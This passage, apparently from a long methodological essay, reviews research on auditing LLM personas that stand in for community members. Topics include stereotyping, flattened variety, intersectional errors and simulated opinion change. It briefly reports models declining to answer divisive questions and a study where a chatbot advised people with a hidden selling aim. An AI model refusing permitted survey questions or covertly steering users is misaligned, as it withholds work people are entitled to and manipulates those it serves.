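Flattening means erasing the differences among a group's members. In the same study, all four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and nearly every measure of diversity. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three of them across 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints that others ignored their pronouns. One actual participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions about who qualifies as non-binary.

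Training a model to produce the most likely text encourages it to give less varied answers than people do. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, did not solve this when Wang and colleagues tried it with GPT-4. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers became nonsense, and even then only their vocabulary was as varied as people's.

Caricature is a related error, in which the persona's identity takes over the answer. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured it by having GPT-4 write three sets of texts. In one, a persona discusses a topic. In another, an unspecified "person" discusses the same topic, and in the third, the persona writes with no topic at all. A classifier first checks whether it can tell the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, the researchers place the texts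 on a line that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona:

exaggeration = (persona on topic − person on topic) ÷ (persona without topic − person on topic)

Each term is the average position of a set of texts on that line. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic much as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that it talks about itself as if it had been given no topic. For example, GPT-4's non-binary persona turned a post about computers and electronics into one about identity.

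In an interview format with survey questions, the non-binary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern personas scored highest for caricature. In simulated forum posts, broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. An auditor who suspects that the older tenants' proxy will mention grandchildren whatever the question can run this test without surveying anyone. But without human answers, the test can't show whether members bring up their identity on a given topic. It also misses stereotypes that fit the topic. Cheng and colleagues' "woman" persona, for example, scored low even though it praised a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier.

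Similar problems appear in models newer than GPT-4. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of writing a persona prompt on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Self-descriptions by non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped and the least varied. Some Hispanic personas answered English prompts in another language, which almost never happened with other groups. On multiple-choice survey questions, though, the models' answers were furthest from those of White respondents and closest to those of Black respondents. A model can therefore represent a group well on one test and badly on the other, so a proxy that will both vote and argue needs both tests.

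Two studies also found that simulated answers varied too little. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), digital twins answering questions about distrust of the health system rarely chose the extreme options. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simulated members of a group gave associations that were more alike than those of real members.

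*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), the largest study, found instead that simulated groups were more divided than real ones. It compared eight models with 15 surveys from the Pew Research Center's American panel. One possible reason for the result is that the models mostly had to divide 1,000 imagined people among the answer options. An unsure model can spread these people across the options, whereas a model that answers as one person tends to repeat the same answer. This is another reason to test the kind of output that the assembly will receive.

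### Differences between groups

Even if each group's answers vary about as much as they should, the proxy may still make the groups too alike or too different. One way to check is to calculate how much of the variation in answers disappears once we know which group each person belongs to. For the tenants, the calculation is:

share explained = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.54 − 0.34)² ÷ (0.36 × 0.64) = 1.6%

The fraction divides the variation between the two age groups by the variation among all tenants. Age explains very little because members of both groups disagree among themselves. Proxy D's figures of 81 and 31 per cent raise the share to 9.8 per cent, so age seems to explain six times as much as it does.

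Chen and colleagues found much larger distortions. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Across their questions, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too wide. A team using the models to pick a target group would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. A council that used such a proxy to decide which tenants most needed persuading could easily meet with the wrong people.

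Proxies can exaggerate the differences between groups as well as flatten them. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, and divided the simulated distance by the human one. A result below 100 per cent means flattening, and a result above 100 means caricature. They tested four open models on questions about values and personality. Personas with only a country label scored between 184 and 501 per cent, while personas with long, detailed profiles scored between 14 and 59 per cent. The detailed personas usually came closest to each country's real answers, so an auditor who looked only at average accuracy would usually have chosen the method that flattened the differences between countries.

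AI proxies can lose much more of the variation in some groups' answers than in others'. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), simulated Nigerians' answers had only 11 per cent of the spread of real answers, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for simulated people from rich Western-type countries.

A ratio can't detect a reversed difference, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. The real gap between older and younger tenants is 20 points. The gaps in Proxies C, D and E are 0, 50 and 20 points, or 0, 250 and 100 per cent of the real gap, so Proxy E gets a perfect score even though it reverses which group is more supportive. This is a realistic worry, since Korean personas in one experiment matched the direction of group differences no more often than chance. The auditor should list the groups from most to least supportive, once for members and once for the proxy, and compare the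 two orders.

### Members of two groups

A proxy that represents older tenants and disabled tenants well may still misrepresent older disabled tenants. Researchers have found this hard to test because such combinations are rare. For example, one round of a large American survey contains roughly thirty Black Republicans.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used each model's errors to test whether it takes both of a person's identities into account. For example, a model might overstate support whenever the prompt mentions old age and understate it whenever the prompt mentions a disability. If it takes both into account, its answers for an older disabled tenant should contain both errors. In 75 to 81 per cent of cases, the errors looked more like those for one identity alone than the two combined. Noise affects this figure, so the researchers calculated that a model that combined identities perfectly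 would score 40.3 per cent and one that always dropped an identity would score 84.3. GPT-4o mini scored 78.4, which is 87 per cent of the way from the first score to the second. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, although the researchers tested them on only two of the surveys.

The models also didn't reliably keep the identity that mattered more. They kept it in 53 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 to 52 per cent expected by chance. They were especially likely to drop race and religion, the two characteristics that made the most difference to real opinions. GPT-4o mini mostly dropped minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic, atheist or Jewish, and kept "White" too often. Instructions to combine both identities or to reason step by step didn't help.

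Real groups follow a simpler pattern, which gives the auditor a baseline. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that Americans who belong to two groups differ from the population by roughly the sum of the two groups' differences. If support is 54 per cent among older tenants, 46 among disabled tenants and 36 overall, the estimate for older disabled tenants is:

54 + 46 − 36 = 64%

Applied to real survey data, this sum misplaced about 6 in every 100 answers, compared with 24 for GPT-4o mini. It requires a survey of each single group on the same question. The finding comes from multiple-choice questions asked in the United States between 2017 and 2021, so it may not hold for tenants elsewhere. But if the auditor already has the two surveys, a proxy is only useful if it is more accurate than this sum.

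### Respondents nobody resembles

People also belong to minorities that no demographic label describes. A tenant might want insulation, oppose any rent increase and distrust the council, while everyone else of her age and income holds a more common combination of views. Testing the proxies one question at a time will not reveal that none of them holds her combination.

Kumagae and Kaneko, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proposed a measure for this in October 2026, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's answers to 100 questions as a point. The distance between two people is their average difference per question, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are one step apart on a five-point scale for 40 questions and agree on the other 60, the distance is 40 × 0.25 ÷ 100 = 0.10. The measure then looks up each real person's nearest simulated neighbour and nearest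 real neighbour:

coverage gap = D(real → simulated) ÷ D(real → other real)

D is the distance within which 95 per cent of the real people have a neighbour of a given kind, simulated or real. The gap is D for simulated neighbours divided by D for real ones. If 95 of 100 tenants have a simulated tenant within 0.25 and another real tenant within 0.20, the gap is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. If a second sample of real people replaces the simulated one, the gap is about 1.

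The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on American respondents to two surveys. They compared the models with statistical baselines. One drew each answer independently from the human totals, so its imaginary people held random combinations of views. Another, a Gaussian copula, reproduced the totals for each question and approximated how answers to pairs of questions are related.

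| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models covered real people less well than the random combinations did. These baselines had an unfair advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko had fitted them to the same groups of people they used for the test. When they fitted the baselines to different people, every model still did worse than every baseline, except that Llama 3.3 70B virtually tied with the independent-answers baseline on the election survey.

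Some stronger settings closed part of the gap. The main test gave the models up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers. Giving them all the earlier answers improved every model's score on both surveys, and in two cases brought it clearly below the independent baseline. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 nano, and the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly beat the independent baseline on the election survey. No setting beat the copula. Generating more people was inefficient. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.17.

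Kumagae and Kaneko also measured in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one, and found two patterns behind these scores. In contraction, simulated people cluster around typical members and leave unusual ones without a match. In the opposite pattern, which they call off-support, a model produces people whose combinations of answers resemble nobody's in the sample. Llama 3.3 70B showed contraction on both surveys, while Qwen3.5 9B produced off-support people on the election survey. The larger GPT-5.4 left fewer real people without a match than the nano version did, but shifted towards contraction. An assembly may find a contracted proxy more believable, because everyone it portrays resembles a real person.

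The measure's 95 per cent cut-off leaves out the 5 people in 100 who are hardest to match. A minority that small could go entirely unrepresented without changing the score. The auditor should therefore also calculate the gap within each group and look at the members with the most distant matches.

### What the remedies can fix

Attempts to reduce stereotyping by adding detail to the profiles have had mixed results. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that giving two open models several personal attributes did not clearly improve how well they reproduced American answers to the World Values Survey overall. Results on most questions changed little, but they worsened disproportionately for a few questions and for under-represented groups. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that accuracy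 still differed between demographic groups when twins had extensive data about each individual.

The source of the detail probably matters. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the long profiles came from a fixed list of attributes that took no account of the country, which may be why they made countries so alike. Interviews with real people are more promising. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) notes that Park and colleagues' interviews narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups. For the older tenants, that means interviewing some of them rather than having a model invent details such as their hobbies.

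Names can work better than labels in prompts. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group, the answers usually moved closer to what members said, though not all the way. They saw less benefit for White men and women. Lutz and colleagues got less stereotyped and generally more varied self-descriptions by using a title and surname, or by presenting the persona's details as an interview. But names bring other associations. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as those of people living in France. Names are also little help in portraying someone who is over 75 or blind.

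Combining different models might restore some variety. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that sampling more personas from a single model did not replace the missing variety, and that the models most faithful to their personas exaggerated the differences between those personas. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that different ways of organising a discussion among agents produced largely different opinions, so combining them produced a wider range of opinions than perfecting one. This is useful for a proxy that only suggests arguments, but it does not establish how many members hold each opinion.

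Dahiya describes a commercial system that groups people by their public writing and trains a separate add-on to one base model for each of 400 groups. In a test on small merchants, predictions for the typical group were off by 22.5 per cent of the answer scale. The company that sells the system ran the test, using questions a model had extracted from merchants' public writing. A simulator can do well on this score while losing the variety in a population, as Dahiya acknowledges, so the result is weak evidence that the mixture of add-ons protects minorities.

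Calibration to known totals adjusts the proxy's answers until they match published figures. It can't repair Proxies C, D and E, because their totals are already correct. Getting the mix of people right isn't enough either. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a simulated population can have exactly the right shares of each age, sex and region and still give biased answers within each group. Kumagae and Kaneko calibrated every question within each group, and all six models then covered real people better than the independent answers did, but still worse than the copula. Calibrating within groups requires a survey of each group, which the auditor didn't have.

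### Reporting each group

The auditor lists the groups before seeing any results, including combinations such as older disabled tenants, and reports each one separately. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that validity has to be established for each way of generating answers and each use, so a change of model or prompt means repeating the whole list. For every group, the report gives the members' figure, the proxy's figure and the smallest error that the sample could reliably reveal. For a percentage, that is approximately:

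smallest detectable error = 2.8 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In this formula, p is the group's true level of support and n is the number of members surveyed. The auditor can use the survey estimate for p. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an error of that size, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The formula assumes a simple random sample and enough runs of the proxy that its figure hardly varies.

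An ordinary survey of 400 tenants would include about 40 people over 75. With p at 0.54, the smallest detectable error is 22 points, and Proxy C's 18-point error would go undetected in nearly four out of ten such surveys. Detecting a 10-point error would take about 195 older tenants, so the auditor has to recruit them well beyond their share of the population. If only ten older disabled tenants take part, even a 40-point error could go unnoticed. The right entry for that group is "not tested", because a pass would treat a lack of data as evidence of accuracy.

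Small samples can also make a proxy look worse than it is. In the study by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, rare combinations such as Republican atheists at first seemed the hardest to simulate, but this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for noise in the human figures. An auditor can estimate that noise by again splitting the group's real answers into two random halves. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that a good proxy will fail on one of them by chance. Auditors should therefore draw a second sample from a group before treating a surprising failure as established.

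## Testing whether the proxy changes its mind as people do

A proxy that reports every group's current opinion correctly still needs to be tested for dynamic fidelity, which is whether the opinions it reports change as people's do. Wali and Tayyab published a procedure for this in September 2026, called the deliberative polling diagnostic.

### The before-and-after test

Members and their proxies answer the same questions before and after the same balanced briefing, and the auditor compares the average change in the members' answers with that in the proxies'. If tenants' support for the insulation plan rose by 18 points, from 36 to 54 per cent, Wali and Tayyab would call a proxy a match if its support rose by a similar amount. A rise of 50 points would be an overshoot, a fall would be a reversal, and a proxy whose support hardly changed would be rigid.

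The human answers came from America in One Room, the weekend of discussion in Dallas. The study used the 72 of its 107 survey items that measured opinions both before and after the event. Of these, 47 were about policy and 5 about how voters saw the other party. The rest covered facts, values and people's sense of political influence. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions as personas of all 526 voters. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as all 526, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 questions as 100 personas. The runs took place in December 2025 and January 2026, with extended reasoning switched off.

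The main results concern views of the other party. Voters and personas rated five statements about "those people" from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree). Most of the statements were hostile (for example, that those people are not thinking clearly), so a negative change mostly means less hostility. The changes in the table come from the study, and the errors are calculated from them.

| | Average change | Error |
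|---|---|---|
| Voters | −0.21 | |
| Prediction of no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Wali and Tayyab classify DeepSeek as rigid, GPT-5.1 as reversing and the other three models as overshooting by a factor of five to seven. GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile, so a bias towards one party can't easily explain the reversal. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from the voters on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with 4 of the 5 statements about the other party. With so few statements, the difference could be due to chance, and it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

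### The no-change baseline

Wali and Tayyab's paper has no table row for a prediction of no change. Adding one shows that all five models did worse than assuming the weekend in Dallas had no effect. DeepSeek came closest because it predicted almost no change.

A little arithmetic shows what a proxy has to do to beat this baseline. The baseline's error is the size of the actual change, so the proxy does better only if:

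|predicted change − actual change| < |actual change|

A predicted change is more accurate than a prediction of no change when it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the actual change. For the voters, whose actual change was −0.21, any prediction between 0 and −0.42 would have been an improvement, but none of the five models' predictions fell in that range. For the tenants, whose support rises from 36 to 54 per cent, any forecast between 36 and 72 per cent would be more accurate than reusing the survey's 36 per cent.

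Every audit needs to compare the proxy with a no-change forecast, which an auditor who has surveyed current opinion already has. If the proxy does worse, the assembly would be better informed by the survey results alone. Without this baseline, an auditor could easily give a proxy too much credit for moving in the right direction. Gemini, Claude and Llama all moved in the right direction, but their forecasts were four to six times as far off as the no-change forecast.

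The baseline, which assumes no change, is hard to beat here because the voters' average barely moved. Individual voters' answers moved by about 2.1 points, but in both directions, so most of the movement cancelled out. DeepSeek got close to the right average without reproducing these individual shifts. About 97 per cent of its answers moved by less than a point, compared with a quarter of the voters'. The baseline does badly where opinion shifts a long way, and would have missed the Dallas Democrats' final rating of the savings bond for newborns by 3.3 points. The auditor should therefore test many questions and report every error, including those on the questions where people changed their minds most.

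### One friendly statement

The averages in the table also contain a mistake, which becomes visible when we separate the five statements.

| Statement about "those people" | Voters | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, though the other side has better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
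| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

The fourth statement is friendly, so more agreement with it means less hostility. Wali and Tayyab note this but average it with the others without reversing its sign, so the voters' growing goodwill cancels out part of their falling hostility. Reversing the sign gives an average change of −0.62 for the voters, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. Gemini then overshoots by a factor of about two, rather than the 6.5 given in the paper. The no-change baseline is still slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.62 against Gemini's 0.69. Wali and Tayyab give results for separate statements only for these two models, so the published figures don't allow the same correction for the other three.

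Gemini looks much worse if we calculate the error for each statement and then average, because its overshoot on the hostile statements no longer offsets the change it missed on the friendly one. Its error is then 1.34 points, compared with 1.15 for GPT-5.1 and 0.62 for predicting no change. An auditor should use this method, since an assembly has to decide on particular proposals.

The first statement shows why the auditor has to look at the change as well as the final answer. The voters barely moved, from 5.97 to 5.96, while GPT-5.1 rose by more than a point, from 4.75 to 6.03, after reading a balanced briefing. GPT-5.1's forecast looks excellent if the auditor compares only the final answers.

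### What else moves the answers

To see whether the briefing's content mattered, Wali and Tayyab replaced it with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, chess and gardening. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became less hostile by 0.75 points. Wali and Tayyab reasonably conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. But the unrelated articles moved the average more than three times as far as a weekend of deliberation moved the voters. Much of the change in their main figures may therefore have nothing to do with the real briefing's arguments.

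The irrelevant text can serve as the proxy's control group, much as voters who only took the surveys did for the deliberators in Dallas. Subtracting its effect gives:

effect of the briefing on GPT-5.1 = 0.50 − (−0.75) = +1.25

effect of the briefing on Gemini = −1.36 − (−0.75) = −0.61

On this measure GPT-5.1's reversal is larger than it first appeared, and less than half of Gemini's change comes from the briefing.

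In another experiment, Wali and Tayyab named the party in each statement and had 326 Democratic and Republican personas judge both the other party and their own. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less hostile to their own (−1.09). Gemini's did the opposite (−0.34 and +0.42). Wali and Tayyab explain such results as "self-sycophancy", in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of working from the briefing. The term suits GPT-5.1, whose personas behaved like caricatures of partisans, better than it suits Gemini. They say Gemini favours the persona's own party, yet Gemini's personas seem to have become more critical of that party, unless the whole rise came from the one friendly statement. They also report no human answers about people's own party, so we don't know how far real voters would have moved.

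*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) reports a similar result for opinions measured at a single moment. The traits in a persona explained far more of the models' answers about misinformation than of people's.

Naming the party had a large effect of its own. The same partisan personas on Gemini moved by about −1.5 with the original wording and −0.34 with the party named, while voters from the two parties moved by about −0.19. With the clearer wording, Gemini therefore slightly beat the no-change baseline, at least on the uncorrected averages. Some of the overshoot may come from the original wording, because each prompt contained a single question and it may not have been clear who "those people" were.

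The deliberate fixes helped less. Asking Gemini to reason step by step, or putting the persona before the briefing, stopped it from reversing on any statement but left its average change more than five times too large. Removing the party label reduced this to 4.3 times. Adding comments from other simulated participants helped GPT-5.1 but made Gemini's overshoot much worse. None of these versions beat the baseline.

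### Giving the model the person's real starting view

In Wali and Tayyab's test, the model gave its second answer without seeing its first. They defend this on the grounds that the voters didn't see their earlier answers either. But voters can remember roughly what they thought the first time. A model that starts afresh has no earlier opinion to revise, so its "change" is the difference between its answers to two separate prompts.

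Sebastian Pohl and colleagues took the other approach in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, published in July 2026. They asked 391 people, representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and ethnicity, about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated a statement on each topic from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview and rated it again. Six models then predicted each person's second rating from a prompt containing the same comments, the person's first rating, their familiarity with the topic, and their demographic and personality details.

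| Model | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | 0.90 |

The bias is the human rating minus the model's, so errors in opposite directions cancel, which makes this test fairly easy to pass. Only Llama's bias was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias but missed the typical person's answer by 0.82 of a step, the second-largest error. The study compares the models with one another but not with the no-change baseline, whose error would be the average distance people moved. Since many people kept their first answer, that baseline could be hard to beat. An auditor could check whether the models beat it using the data Pohl and colleagues have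 released.

The spread of final answers from all six models differed significantly from that of people's answers. The models mostly gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by a single step, whereas people tended to keep their rating or change it by more. This can affect a vote even when the average is right. Two tenants who each move from "disagree" to "neutral" raise the average as much as one who moves from "disagree" to "agree", but only the tenant who reaches "agree" becomes a supporter of the plan.

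The models were no better than chance at ranking the three comments by how convincing each person found them. Some models' answers also depended on the wording of the statement. After reading the comments, Gemini 3 Flash lowered support for a basic income by 0.54 when the statement favoured it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. People's support fell by about the same amount either way (0.43 and 0.36).

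When the researchers took away the real first ratings and had the models guess those too, all six underestimated how many people began with strong opinions, and their final answers then differed significantly from people's. A proxy for someone who has never been surveyed always has to start from a guess like this. A proxy that updates its view several times may have the same problem, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift.

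Another study that supplied real starting views does allow a comparison with a baseline that assumes no change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as selling something. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and four models predicted the second rating from the first and the transcript. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of between 0.38 and 0.46, but the predictions were at best slightly more accurate than assuming no change. That assumption would have been off by 15.8 points on average, because that is how far people moved. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points, and those of the other three models by between 15.3 and 16.6.

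GPT-4o therefore improved on the baseline by about a tenth, and the other models roughly matched the baseline. The models look a little better on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, scoring 20 to 22 points against about 22 for predicting no change. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

### Why the results clash

Wali and Tayyab found large overshoots, while Pohl and colleagues found little bias and steps that were too small. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its average change was off by 12 per cent of the length of the scale in the first study, and its average final answer was off by 3 per cent in the second.

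The known starting view is probably the most important difference. When a model is told that a person disagrees, it can stay close to that answer, and the rest of the prompt has less influence. The topics also differed, since Pohl and colleagues avoided subjects closely tied to identity and used ones such as penalty shootouts. A stereotype of the persona could distort answers most on questions about hostility between parties. On policy questions, GPT-5.1's average change in Wali and Tayyab's test was within 0.04 points of the voters', but 12 of 47 questions moved in the wrong direction, so errors in both directions must be partly cancelling out in the average.

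The third difference is that Pohl's participants and models read the same three comments, whereas in Wali and Tayyab's study only the voters had the weekend of discussion. If an organiser wants the proxy to forecast what members would think after such a weekend, the voters' final answers are the right standard, however little the model received. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether models respond to information as people do. Information alone had little or no effect in earlier deliberative polls, so voters who only read the briefing might hardly have changed their answers, and DeepSeek's "rigidity" would then have been correct.

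GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to excuse this way. Wali and Tayyab cite a 2019 study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, which covered 52 issues and 10,100 people and found almost no cases where information pushed opinions in the opposite direction. But that study was about factual corrections, and nobody has tested how these voters would have reacted to the briefing alone.

No study has varied the starting view, the topic and the treatment one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown. Even with real starting data, agents may not be able to simulate a full deliberation. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents built from real respondents' records failed to reproduce both the initial opinions and the later changes in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors.

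### How easily proxies give way

Other studies suggest that many proxies are too easily persuaded. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models the demographic and personality details of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had rated a statement about immigration or fuel, seen how a few others rated it, and then been allowed to change their rating. The models changed their ratings more than people did. For people, the correlation between their distance from the others' average and their own change was 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for 8. The models had to invent their starting views, which matched people's only weakly. The models in Pohl's study failed under the same condition.

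*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found the opposite. When asked to consider the other side of an issue, people's digital twins changed their views less than the people themselves did, though a slight difference in wording may have contributed.

How the prompt frames the task may explain some of this disagreement. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested eight models on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. It used 3,016 successful replies, each paired with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion. When told to answer as the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster. When told to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, it accepted only about one in six of them, but it also missed most of the replies that had worked. All eight models were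 harder to persuade as observers. A proxy normally answers in the first person, so an auditor should test it that way and not assume that good results as an observer carry over.

Even the best of the eight, GPT-5.5, classified only 59 per cent of the replies correctly in the first person. Always predicting "no change" would have scored 50 per cent, because half of the replies were successful by design. The same prediction would do much better in an ordinary discussion, where most replies persuade nobody. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) used a harder baseline on the same forum. The researchers stopped each discussion partway through and had two Llama 3.1 models estimate the probability that its author would change their mind. Both models did worse than always forecasting the overall success rate, and they remained slightly worse after the researchers adjusted their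 estimates using some of the real outcomes.

### What persuades people and what persuades models

A proxy might change its mind about as often as its constituents but in response to different arguments. In the paired Reddit replies, people were more likely to accept arguments that brought in something new, while the models were more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42 per cent of the original posters but 24 per cent of the simulated ones, although such replies were rare. Replies that drew on the writer's credentials or experience tended to persuade the models more than they persuaded people. If tenants are moved by a neighbour's account of a winter in a damp flat, their proxy may underrate it and give too much weight to an engineer's report.

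People also judge an argument by who supports it. In motivated reasoning, people process information so as to reach a conclusion they already prefer, such as their party's position. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, used ten models to repeat four American experiments on this, originally run with 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to have to justify their party membership moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The models followed the human pattern weakly at best. In the two experiments that measured change against a control group, they got the direction right (up, down or no significant change) in 17 to 71 per cent of conditions. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to analyse all four experiments. If a proxy declines to answer divisive questions,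 an assembly won't get its constituents' views when it most needs them.

Pate and colleagues mainly tested models without personas, so their results are better evidence about the models than about proxies. In the one experiment they repeated with demographic personas, the models still failed to reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues use "base" to mean a model without a persona, and the models they tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are ordinary assistants. Wali and Tayyab misread the study when they cite it as a sign that the problem may exist before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

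The most encouraging result comes from a simpler task. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who rated how accurate political headlines seemed. About half of them also saw a label with an AI system's verdict, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For each of 63 combinations of headline, label and political affiliation, the researchers calculated the difference between ratings with and without the label. GPT-5.2's differences correlated with people's at 0.86 and were similar in size. Gemma 2 9B had almost the same correlation (0.85), but its differences were too small, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a proxy's ratings shift by the right amount. Llama 3.2 3B greatly exaggerated the label's effect.

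GPT-5.2's success shows that a model with only a short persona can sometimes reproduce a human response to new information. But readers could take their conclusion more or less directly from the label, while tenants briefed on insulation have to weigh a warmer bedroom against a higher rent.

### A fairer test

A better version of the diagnostic would survey three groups of members twice. Between surveys, the first group receives nothing, the second reads the briefing, and the third reads it and attends the meeting. The auditor can then subtract the first group's change from the second's to find the briefing's effect on people. The briefing's effect on the proxy is the proxy's change after the briefing minus its change after an irrelevant text of the same length. Comparing the two effects shows whether the proxy responds to information as members do. The third group's final answers let the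 auditor check whether the proxy can forecast members' considered view, which is what the assembly wants to know.

The auditor should run the proxy both with members' real starting answers and without them, because the difference shows how much its accuracy depends on a survey. The questions should name the group they are about, and the auditor should reverse the scores of any friendly statements before averaging. If the model will reason in use, the auditor should let it reason in the test. Companies have released successors to all five models in Wali and Tayyab's test, so its figures are a reason to test a current proxy, not a substitute for doing so.

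One American poll from 2019 is also too little to generalise from. Hewitt and colleagues used before-and-after results from four large American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on democratic reform, climate and energy, and AI. The Stanford laboratory behind them has run more than 150 such polls, which would be enough to show whether a model overshoots in general or only on hostility between parties. At least one poll has to be newer than the model, because many of the results are public and the model may have seen them in training.

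Measuring a small change takes a large sample. If tenants' answers varied as much as those of the Dallas voters, a meeting of 200 would let the auditor measure the average change on one question only to within about 0.4 points either way on the 0–10 scale. That margin is about twice the size of the −0.21 change in Wali and Tayyab's main result, so the auditor could not tell such a change from no change. With 200 tenants, it makes sense to concentrate on questions where the briefing contains something most of them don't know, such as the ban on evictions during the works, because those questions are the most likely to produce a change large enough to measure.

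## Testing whether simulated discussion behaves like discussion

An organiser who can't afford to bring 200 tenants together could let 200 proxies discuss the insulation plan and then ask for their opinions. The result is evidence of the tenants' considered view only if the proxies start with roughly the opinions tenants hold and respond to one another roughly as tenants would. The transcripts can be convincing even when these conditions aren't met.

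Chaemin Jang and colleagues tested both conditions in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the study that tried to recreate a South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors. Between August and October 2026 they ran Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1, Qwen 3.8 Flash and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-luna and GPT-6-sol), all with reasoning switched off. They first compared personas with national surveys, then had the personas debate, and finally recreated the reactor poll.

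### Starting opinions

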